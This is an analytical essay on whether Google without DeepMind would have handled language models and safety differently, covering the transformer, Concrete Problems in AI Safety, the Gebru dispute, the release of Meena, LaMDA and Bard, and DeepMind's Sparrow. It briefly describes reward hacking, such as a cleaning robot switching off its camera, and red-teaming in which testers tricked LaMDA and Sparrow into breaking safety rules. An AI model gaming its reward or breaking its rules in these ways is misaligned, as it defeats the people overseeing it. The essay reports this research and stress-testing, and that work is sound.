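Google would almost certainly have had large language models without DeepMind. In 2017 eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google Brain or elsewhere in Google Research, published the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model since. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose track of its beginning, while a transformer processes all the words together. For each word, it scores how relevant every other word is, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends in information from the other words in those proportions. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", "trophy" should get the largest share for "it". Many chips can do these calculations at the same time, which made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

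MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) traces Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 to this design. BERT (2018) learned by guessing words that its trainers had hidden, and by 2020 it was part of Google's search engine. It had 340 million weights, according to a list of twelve recent models in Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Google's Switch-C, from early 2021, had 1.57 trillion, about 4,600 times as many as BERT and nine times as many as GPT-3. The comparison with GPT-3 overstates Google's lead, because Switch-C activates only a small fraction of its weights for each word. Still, none of the twelve models came from DeepMind. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, which used all of its 540 billion weights for every word.

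The transformer grew out of research on machine translation, which Google had commercial reasons to improve regardless of who owned DeepMind. Brain's researchers also built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, so a Google without DeepMind would still have had to decide whether to release one. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built on it. If the later race to release chatbots was harmful, publishing it counts against Google Brain, although publication was normal in the field and hardly anyone at the time foresaw a race.

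### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Brain's best-known work on safety is Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Three of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Brain. The others were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed AI, and used an imaginary cleaning robot to describe five problems with three causes:

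- The designers give the robot the wrong goal. It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish (a side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- The designers know what they want but can't check often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object (scalable oversight).
- The goal is right but the learning goes wrong. While trying out ways to mop, the robot may put a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or it may apply habits from an office in a factory where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

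"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains why some obvious solutions fail. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present state and its starting state, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This baseline is also hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage.

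These problems apply to machines far more powerful than cleaning robots, but the authors deliberately avoided talk of catastrophe. They thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote on Google's research blog that the five problems were minor today but important for future systems. The authors may have chosen this framing out of conviction or out of tact. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalls that researchers at that year's White House symposia on AI often insisted that talks cover only short-term issues. Either way, Brain was willing to support research on long-term safety that its authors presented as engineering.

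Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, still uses its categories. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) is more critical. It compares three of the paper's five problems with real cases and argues that existing frameworks leave out important parts of them.

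DeepMind had some part in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper thanks nine people for detailed feedback, including Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, and credits one idea to their colleague Greg Wayne. Google released it barely two weeks after DeepMind announced work with Oxford researchers on a kill switch for AI, according to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*. Legg's example may have made the subject more respectable at Google. But the paper also thanks the Brain team for encouraging its publication, and two of its six authors had written informally about AI safety before, so Brain might well have produced something similar without him.

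Amodei left Brain for OpenAI within months of the publication of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Olah followed in 2018. Both co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Of the paper's outside authors, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI and later started a non-profit for alignment research, John Schulman stayed at OpenAI until 2024, and Jacob Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Amodei and Olah were Brain's most prominent safety researchers, so if Google's purchase of DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI, it also indirectly weakened Brain's safety work.

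### Research on failures and bias

Google's researchers were studying the weaknesses of neural networks before the company owned DeepMind. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and several colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever, described adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network misidentify what they show. A year later Ian Goodfellow and two Google colleagues published a simple method for making them. The attacker calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. Mislabeling a picture is a much narrower problem than escaping human control, but this work is some of the best evidence about the baseline because it began before the sale, when DeepMind could hardly have influenced it.

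At Brain, Olah worked mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In one technique, researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust it until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. The result suggests what that part detects, such as fur or the edge of a wheel. If interpretability worked well enough on a language model, developers could look inside the model for dangerous tendencies instead of waiting for them to appear in its answers.

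Other Google researchers concentrated on harms that were already happening. Before joining Google, Timnit Gebru co-wrote a 2018 study of facial recognition. The study found error rates of up to 35% for dark-skinned women and almost no errors for white men, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. An average can hide such a gap. If one face in ten belongs to a group with a 35% error rate and the rate for everyone else is 1%, the overall rate is only 4.4%. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues responded to this kind of problem by proposing model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and report its performance separately for different groups.

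### The advisory council of 2019

Google's attempt at outside oversight went badly. On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced an eight-member council that would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness. Kent Walker was Google's head of global affairs, so the council was a project of the whole company and not of Brain in particular.

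Employees objected to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* says thousands signed an open letter against her, and that another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Including a drone company's chief executive also revived worries about military AI, according to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). Google ended its AI ethics council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

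Google's staff could object because they knew who the council's members were. DeepMind's ethics and safety board kept its membership secret and had avoided such a revolt. Google could have replaced one or two members and carried on. Instead, the company said in the statement Time quotes that it was going back to the drawing board, and Walker's updated announcement promised to seek outside opinions in other ways. Google's managers gave up the council so easily that they probably did not think they needed its advice very much. Still, the episode suggests that Google would have tried some form of outside oversight even without DeepMind, though focused on fairness and facial recognition instead of AGI.

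### Gebru, Mitchell and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell led a team of twelve on AI ethics at Google, according to the Reuters investigation *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (Insurance Journal, 2020). That year they and three other Google researchers wrote a paper on language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of her colleagues there. They called the models stochastic parrots because they thought the models string together likely words without understanding them.

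The draft of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made four main complaints. Training large models takes a lot of electricity and money. The training text includes racist and sexist material, and there is too much of it for anyone to check. Work on ever larger models takes effort away from better approaches. Fluent text fools people. MIT Technology Review gives an example from 2017, when Facebook's translation system turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" and police arrested him. "Stochastic Parrots" did not warn that machines might escape human control, and its view that language models understand nothing makes that danger seem more remote. The dispute is therefore mostly evidence of how Google treated critics.

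Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, defended the company in an email that Platformer published along with one from Gebru. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that Gebru and her coauthors shared this one a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers later found that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. In Gebru's account, she told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, sent it to more than 30 researchers, and heard nothing from those staff for two months except requests for updates. Then her manager's manager ordered her to retract it. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she could not find out who had written them.

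Gebru asked for the reviewers' names and exact comments. Dean said she threatened to resign if she did not get them, and that Google accepted her resignation. According to Data Center Dynamics, she had offered to leave after an appropriate period, but Google ended her employment immediately and cut off her accounts. Google also reportedly objected to an email in which she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. Both sides agree that she set conditions and Google refused them. It seems generous to call this a resignation, though, since she was still asking to negotiate a leaving date.

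Dean may be right about the deadline, but his criticism of the paper's references is less convincing. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If the references were incomplete, Google could have asked for revisions instead of a retraction.

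More than 1,400 Google employees had signed a protest letter by 4 December 2020. AI News (2021) reports that an engineering director, David Baker, left after 16 years. According to NDTV, Dean later apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai announced that Google would judge executives partly on diversity goals.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and said she had been trying to raise concerns about Gebru's firing. Both accounts may be true, since she could have broken security rules while collecting evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether the same conduct would have led Google to dismiss an employee it had no quarrel with.

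When the paper appeared in March 2021, it listed Gebru under her own name and Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) names the three Google researchers missing from the published version: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. She had earlier asked MIT Technology Review not to identify her Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions.

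Google had begun tightening its control over research before the dispute. Employees told Reuters that in June 2020 it began asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on sensitive topics such as facial analysis, race, gender and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to present its technology negatively. One manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from real problems. A draft of the paper mentioned disinformation and political polarisation, while the published version said that such systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

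But Google also published a paper showing how language models could reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails before it came out, and the researchers removed a discussion of the legal risks. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Google tolerated a lot of research on harm, especially if it did not embarrass the company.

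This gives a mixed picture of a Google without DeepMind. Its managers might have ignored or pushed out an employee who warned about a dangerous product. But Google was very averse to reputational risk even without DeepMind's influence, and managers who worried this much about the tone of a research paper would surely have worried about a chatbot insulting people in public.

### The two laboratories compared

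Few of the figures needed for a fair comparison are public.

| Point of comparison | Google Brain and its neighbours in Google Research | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on long-term risk | Three authors of *Concrete Problems* in 2016, two of whom had left by the end of 2018; no full count | A dedicated safety team; no comparable count |
| Staff working on present harms | Twelve on the ethical AI team in 2020, plus others elsewhere | A research unit on ethics and society from 2017; no comparable count |
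| Freedom to publish criticism | More than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year; at least three requests to soften papers and one order to retract | Outside health reviewers published freely; no widely reported dispute over a staff paper |
| Senior people who spoke publicly of catastrophic risk before the merger | No leader well known for doing so | At least two, Legg and Hassabis |

DeepMind was stronger on long-term risk because Legg had made it a subject people there could build a career on, while at Brain the work depended on a few researchers who soon left. Brain's leaders also said much less about catastrophe. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Brain, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, although he had moved to Baidu by then. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Brain for a decade but gave his well-known warnings only in May 2023, when he left Google.

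Brain and neighbouring Google teams may have had a better record than DeepMind on present harms until 2020. They had people willing to criticise Google's main products, and model cards were a practical improvement. DeepMind's apparently better treatment of critics is hard to interpret, because a DeepMind researcher who criticised language models in 2020 threatened very little of DeepMind's business, whereas Google was already using BERT in its search engine. DeepMind was also secretive, so a similar dispute there might never have become public.

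### How far Brain can stand in for Google alone

Brain was not independent of DeepMind. The two laboratories shared an owner, lawyers and computing power, and DeepMind rented chips from Brain for AlphaGo. If both behaved cautiously, Google's lawyers may be the reason. If Brain rushed to publish, it may have been competing with DeepMind for money and attention, which it would not have needed to do at a Google without DeepMind.

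People and ideas also moved between Brain and DeepMind. Legg's comments on *Concrete Problems* probably made Brain's record look slightly better than that of a Google without DeepMind. Recruitment could have made it look worse, because a young researcher who worried about AGI had an obvious reason to choose the laboratory whose founders shared the worry. Krakovna, who had commented on drafts of *Concrete Problems*, later joined DeepMind's safety team. Geoffrey Irving, whom *Concrete Problems* also thanked, went from Brain to OpenAI and then to DeepMind. Dean also had less reason to build his own safety team when Google was already paying for one in London.

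The baseline could depend heavily on how many of DeepMind's researchers would have joined Google anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three people at Brain and fifteen at DeepMind work on long-term risk. If none of the fifteen would have joined Google without the purchase, the baseline is three people and the purchase added fifteen. If 20% of them would have joined, the baseline is six and the purchase added twelve. If 60% would have joined, the baseline is twelve and the purchase added six.

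The right percentage depends on what would have happened to DeepMind if Google had not bought it. If Facebook had bought it, most of these people would probably have followed Legg there, and Brain's actual record would be a fairly good guide to Google without DeepMind. If DeepMind had collapsed, Google would have hired more of them, and Brain's record would understate how well Google would have done. A sale to Facebook was the more likely outcome, so a modest correction in Google's favour seems about right.

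### Finding

Google Brain and neighbouring teams invented the transformer, produced an influential paper on long-term safety and did useful work on present harms, but Google forced out both leaders of its ethics team, Gebru and Mitchell. Without DeepMind, Google would almost certainly have built large language models at about the same time, and it would probably have done somewhat more safety research than Brain did. It would also have treated its critics much as it treated Gebru and Mitchell. DeepMind added a larger and more lasting effort on long-term risk, and leaders who spoke openly about catastrophe. Confidence is high about the language models and moderate about the research on long-term risk, because headcounts are missing. It is low about whether DeepMind gave its own critics more freedom, because so little of what happened inside it became public.

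## Why Google kept its own chatbots from the public until 2023

Google had a capable chatbot by January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it did not open one to the general public until March 2023. Researchers outside DeepMind built Google's chatbots and repeatedly asked to release them. Google's refusals are the best evidence of how careful it would have been without DeepMind.

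### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018, and researchers at Google Brain developed it with him. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) reported in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that it had 2.6 billion weights and was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. They asked people to judge whether each response made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They needed the second test because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Averaged over the two tests, Meena scored 79% and humans scored 86%. The score did not measure offensiveness, so a cruel remark could get full marks if it made sense and was specific to the conversation.

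Meena's team wanted to release the chatbot, even if only to researchers at first, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020. His account appears in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some employees also had in mind Microsoft's embarrassment with Tay, a chatbot it withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

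### LaMDA and the departure of its builders

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined the project from Google Brain, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access, to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, and later to open a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives would not approve the demonstration. In May 2021 Pichai showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

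Pichai was willing to lose two of Google's most valuable researchers, Shazeer and De Freitas, rather than commit to releasing their chatbot. When they prepared to leave, he personally asked them to stay but would not promise a release, Fox Business reports. They left in late 2021 to found Character, whose chatbots imitate people such as Socrates.

LaMDA did have serious faults, which Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described in detail. The largest version had 137 billion weights, about 50 times as many as Meena. Making the model bigger improved its conversation but hardly improved its safety, because a model trained only to predict text imitates the unsafe parts of that text too. The researchers therefore trained it further:

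1. Paid workers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some of them deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
2. Other workers checked each response against a list of safety objectives based on Google's AI Principles. A response passed if, for each objective, at least two of three workers found no violation.
3. LaMDA learned to predict these ratings. It could then write several possible responses, discard those it rated unsafe, and choose the best of the rest.

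This made LaMDA much safer, though its responses were still less safe than those the paid workers wrote themselves. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that most of their testers found common problems but missed rare ones.

To improve accuracy, Google's researchers trained LaMDA to look things up before answering. In one conversation, its first draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although his career was nearly over before her first solo exhibitions. Its search found no support for this, so it mentioned her Japanese flower arranging instead. When LaMDA could search, known sources supported 73.2% of its responses that made factual claims, and it cited sources in 65% of the cases that required them.

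Although respectable for a research project, an accuracy of 73.2% is poor for a company that people trust to answer questions. Google Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users. If each had asked LaMDA one factual question a month, it would have given about 134 million unsupported answers every month, though not all would have been false.

### Lemoine and the AI Test Kitchen

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who worked on LaMDA, became convinced it was sentient. According to Fortune (2023), he told the Washington Post that it resembled a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Google fired him in the summer of 2022 for publishing his conversations with LaMDA, and said his concerns had no merit.

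Lemoine also says that Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022 but dropped the idea because his conclusions were causing controversy inside the company. He has a reason to exaggerate his own importance. If he is right, Google came close to releasing a chatbot six months before ChatGPT, and held back because of internal controversy, not because it had found a new danger.

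At that conference Google announced the AI Test Kitchen, an app that let small groups of people try LaMDA from August 2022. Its three demonstrations were deliberately narrow. In one, the chatbot was supposed to talk only about dogs. The app was a sensible, low-risk way to learn from users, and it shows that Google was not opposed to all public access. Few people noticed it, and three months later ChatGPT launched to the general public without being confined to set topics.

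### The staff meeting and the code red

At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google was losing its lead to less cautious companies. According to Gizmodo, which relied on CNBC's report of the meeting, Pichai and Jeff Dean replied that a start-up had little to lose, while a bad chatbot from Google could damage people's trust in its other products.

This is strong evidence that Google was wary of damaging its reputation, because Pichai and Dean were defending an unpopular decision to their own staff, and concern for the public would have been a more flattering reason. They may also have cared about harm but thought that ambitious employees would find a business argument more convincing. Google's executives sounded more high-minded elsewhere. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes James Manyika, a senior vice president,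 who spoke at a conference the same month of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". At an antitrust trial the following autumn, executives testified, according to Fortune (2023), that Google had moved slowly because AI was dangerously powerful, an explanation that also helped Google's defence.

Google's caution was ending by the time of the staff meeting or soon after it. Its managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT that December. Grant and Metz, who obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups and that Google had reassigned people from research and from Trust and Safety to build AI products. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if they called it an experiment (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023). Jen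 Gennai, who ran the group responsible for applying the AI Principles, told her staff that a fairness score didn't have to reach 99 percent for a launch and that 80 or 85 might be enough. Products still had to score 100 percent on child safety.

### Bard

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value when the press noticed. The error hurt Google's reputation, as some executives had feared, but the company continued with Bard.

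One employee who tested Bard called it a pathological liar. Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal plea not to launch it.

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. She removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to people quoted in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today). Gennai replied that she had corrected mistakes and added further risks, and that reviewers had no say over whether an experiment went ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards.

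Gennai's version is nearly as damaging to Google as her critics'. If she is right, calling Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' say over whether to release it, even though Google intended it for the public. Kent Walker, by then Google's top lawyer, had already told a council of research and safety executives that AI releases were the company's priority. In a recording, Gennai used the words "Let's get in line" when summarizing his message.

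Google opened Bard to a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Fortune (2023) reports that Pichai had told employees "things will go wrong", though about 80,000 of them had tested it first. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, later denied in court that Google had rushed. Her denial is hard to reconcile with Victor's report, in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, that managers asked for "Bard speed", which meant finishing some legal reviews in a day and preparing a feature in a week when it might once have taken three months.

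### Six explanations

People inside and outside Google have given several explanations for its earlier caution. Each implies a prediction about how Google would behave once a rival had released a chatbot.

| Explanation | Prediction after a rival's release | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | A quick release with disclaimers, since users now expect chatbots to make mistakes and Google looks slow | Released Bard within four months and called it an experiment |
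| Protection of search advertising | A quick release, since losing users to a rival is worse than losing some clicks on advertisements | Released Bard quickly, on a separate site from its search engine |
| Cost per query | A small model or limited access, since a rival's release does not make answers cheaper | Used a lightweight version of LaMDA and a waiting list |
| Inaccuracy | More delay until the answers improve | Released Bard although testers found dangerous errors |
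| Fear of regulators | Continued caution, especially where regulators are strict | Released Bard quickly in two countries, but not in the European Union until July 2023 |
| Ethical review | Reviewers can still stop a release | Released Bard after two reviewers advised against it |

Ethical review and concerns about inaccuracy may have helped keep Google's chatbots from the public before ChatGPT, when Google had little to lose by waiting, but they did not stop it from releasing one in 2023, once it faced competition. Ethical review was also weaker than Google's public statements suggested. Two employees told Bloomberg that reviews of most products were still voluntary in 2023.

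In the reported discussions, Google's managers talked about speed, priorities and what the public would forgive. Their decision to release Bard does not seem to have depended on how much harm withholding it would prevent. Someone who sincerely cared about safety could still reasonably have changed their mind after ChatGPT. An estimated 100 million people were already using a rival's chatbot each month, so withholding Bard would have prevented much less harm than withholding LaMDA had in 2021.

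Fear of regulators is a better explanation for the delay. A presentation that the New York Times described in January 2023 listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks of Google's AI plans. Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator delayed Bard's release in the European Union, but did not stop Google from launching it elsewhere.

Google would have released Bard quickly whether it had held back its chatbots to protect its reputation or its advertising revenue. The Justice Department argued at the antitrust trial that the speed of the release proved Google had held back its technology to protect its search monopoly. Google did have a motive. Grant and Metz note that digital advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, and a user who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an advertisement. But a company worried only about its reputation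 would have moved just as fast once ChatGPT had made chatbots' mistakes familiar.

Google's refusal to release Meena in 2020 is better evidence of its motives. Giving a few researchers access to a small model would have cost almost nothing and taken no noticeable business from search, so neither cost nor advertising explains the refusal well. Concern about reputation explains it better, since a single racist transcript from a researcher could have produced a week of bad headlines. Google also published the transformer and the designs of both Meena and LaMDA, which suggests it wasn't trying to suppress the technology. Reputation was therefore probably the main reason for the caution, and advertising probably added to it when the proposal was to change the search engine itself. Cost better explains the small model and waiting list of the 2023 launch than the years of delay.

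### Other large companies

Microsoft is a useful comparison because it never owned DeepMind. Its chatbot Tay had already embarrassed it, and its ethicists warned about a planned chatbot ten months before Google's reviewers objected to Bard. Microsoft released the Bing chatbot anyway, and in March 2023 it laid off what remained of one of its ethics teams. Its partnership with OpenAI makes the comparison imperfect, but a large company could evidently become cautious after an embarrassment, and abandon that caution when it saw a chance to win, without owning DeepMind.

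Meta took more risk than Google. It opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. That November it released Galactica, a language model for science, and took the public demo down after three days of ridicule. A famous company could take this risk before ChatGPT, so Google without DeepMind would not necessarily have refused. But Meta did not sell itself as a source of reliable answers, so it had less to lose from false ones.

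### Signs of DeepMind's influence

The Wall Street Journal, New York Times and Bloomberg reporters who reconstructed these decisions do not describe anyone from DeepMind refusing a release or urging Google to refuse one. *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* cites a list of 21 risks from language models by researchers mostly at DeepMind, but that list appeared in December 2021, after Google had refused to release Meena and at about the time Shazeer and De Freitas left. The paper's acknowledgements also list Mustafa Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google, without describing what he did.

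Suleyman has since called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" and claimed that Google nearly released its chatbot first, according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. His account and Lemoine's both suggest that Google's restraint was less certain than it looks in hindsight. That makes it slightly more plausible that someone swayed the decision, though neither account shows that anyone at DeepMind did.

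The Decoder reports that Hassabis, Pichai and Dean signed a statement on the promise and risks of AI in January 2023. Google announced Bard about three weeks later. If Hassabis objected in private, he failed to stop the launch.

### Finding

Google withheld Meena and LaMDA from general use for about three years, then released Bard within four months of ChatGPT. A Google without DeepMind would probably have done much the same, assuming OpenAI still released ChatGPT when it did. There is perhaps an 85% chance that it would have had no general public chatbot before ChatGPT, and a 95% chance that it would have released one during 2023. DeepMind probably had almost no effect on the decision to withhold the earlier chatbots. Even if its leaders would have blocked half of the releases that Google's managers allowed, they would have raised the chance of no release before ChatGPT only from 85% to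 about 92%. They evidently did not prevent the release in 2023. Confidence is fairly high because Google's managers repeatedly refused their own researchers for reasons that had nothing to do with DeepMind, though Hassabis could have influenced Pichai in a private conversation that left no record.

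## Why DeepMind did not release Sparrow

DeepMind published a paper about its chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022, almost ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but never released Sparrow to the public. One of the project's supervisors gave Sparrow's flaws as the reason, and Demis Hassabis called for caution that autumn, so DeepMind may have held Sparrow back out of concern for safety. Several less flattering explanations also fit. DeepMind's handling of two earlier language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, helps in choosing among these explanations.

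### How Sparrow worked

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* how they turned it into a chatbot for factual questions. They first gave Chinchilla a hand-written sample of good conversation to imitate. Then they wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". To write the rules, they drew on published research about the harms of language models and asked an in-house legal expert about those on legal, financial and medical advice.

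Paid testers supplied two kinds of judgement:

- In one task, they saw several possible replies and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply.
- In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to trick the chatbot into breaking it, and reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a rule model, which estimates the chance that a conversation breaks a given rule.

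Asking about specific rules made testers' judgements more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 when they judged conversations against specific rules and 0.37 when they judged the same conversations against one general rule about harm.

DeepMind then trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method it had used for games. Sparrow continued conversations, often writing the user's messages as well as its own, and the training adjusted its weights so that it produced more replies that the two models scored highly.

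Sparrow could also cite evidence from the web. For each reply it wrote four answers without looking anything up, composed two Google searches, and wrote four more answers, each based on a short passage from one of the search results. The user saw whichever of the eight scored best, next to the passage if the answer relied on one. The score was

**score = expected preference × (rule 1 × rule 2 × … × rule n)^(1/n)**

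Each rule's number is the estimated chance that the reply follows that rule. The root reduces the penalty for breaking a single rule. If a reply has a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules but only a 10% chance of following the last, the second factor is still about 0.90, compared with 0.99 for a reply that has a 99% chance of following every rule. A reply that people would like slightly more could therefore be chosen even though it very likely broke a rule.

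### How well it worked

When Sparrow gave evidence for an answer, testers judged the answer both plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. The sample was 220 answers, so the standard error is about three percentage points. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) applies the 78% to factual questions in general, which slightly overstates Sparrow's performance. Sparrow offered evidence for only 84% of the replies that testers thought needed it, so about 66% of those replies (0.84 × 0.78) had adequate evidence.

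An answer supported by a web page can still be false, because the page may be wrong. The researchers checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves and rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They added that mistakes would not be hard to find for anyone who looked for them.

When testers tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The original version, Chinchilla with only the sample conversation to guide it, broke the rules roughly three times as often. But training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Sparrow often found web pages that supported bad answers on these subjects, and to protect the testers' well-being, the researchers had collected fewer attempts to break these rules. Training also made some biases worse. When the right answer was "I don't know",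 Sparrow gave that answer less often after training and chose a stereotype more often.

An 8% failure rate is respectable for a prototype but poor for a public service. If a million people talked to Sparrow each day and one in a hundred tried to make it break a rule, it would break one about 800 times a day.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the Sparrow project's supervisors, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it thought the system had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He said of business uses, "We're not close to there." Glaese and colleagues wrote that Sparrow's rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". They presented Sparrow as a base for further research on safety, and DeepMind called it a research model and proof of concept. They chose conversation partly because they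 hoped chatbots could eventually help people supervise more capable AI.

Irving's explanation is credible because the paper documents the flaws and he gave it before ChatGPT's success led people to ask why DeepMind was behind. But DeepMind could have held Sparrow back to protect users, its own reputation, or both, since a chatbot that insults people can hurt them and embarrass the company that made it.

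### What DeepMind's leaders said

Hassabis told Time, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He compared some AI developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Time published the interview in January 2023, but Perrigo (2025) says in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that it took place in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. So Hassabis was not responding to ChatGPT, and his company had not just fallen behind, which would have given him an obvious reason to ask everyone to slow down.

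Hassabis's comments about Sparrow are harder to interpret. According to Time, DeepMind was considering a "private beta", a trial for a limited group of users, some time in 2023. It was waiting in order to work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and Hassabis said it was right to be cautious about that. But Sparrow could already cite sources in September 2022. DeepMind presumably wanted it to do so more reliably. That is a sensible reason for delay, but any company might give the same reason for holding back an unfinished product.

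DeepMind's plans soon became more ambitious. In February 2023 it was working to compete with ChatGPT, according to Fulterer's interview in the Swiss newspaper NZZ, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (2023). In Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (March 2023), Hassabis said developers had to be "bold and responsible", and Sparrow was still due for a wider release that year. About five months after ChatGPT's launch, he made his "wartime" remark to Mallaby and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

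At the end of May 2023, Hassabis and Shane Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman signed it too, six months after his company released ChatGPT. Signing is weak evidence of restraint, because signers did not have to delay anything. It is better evidence that they believed in the risk, at least for Legg, who had been saying much the same since 2011.

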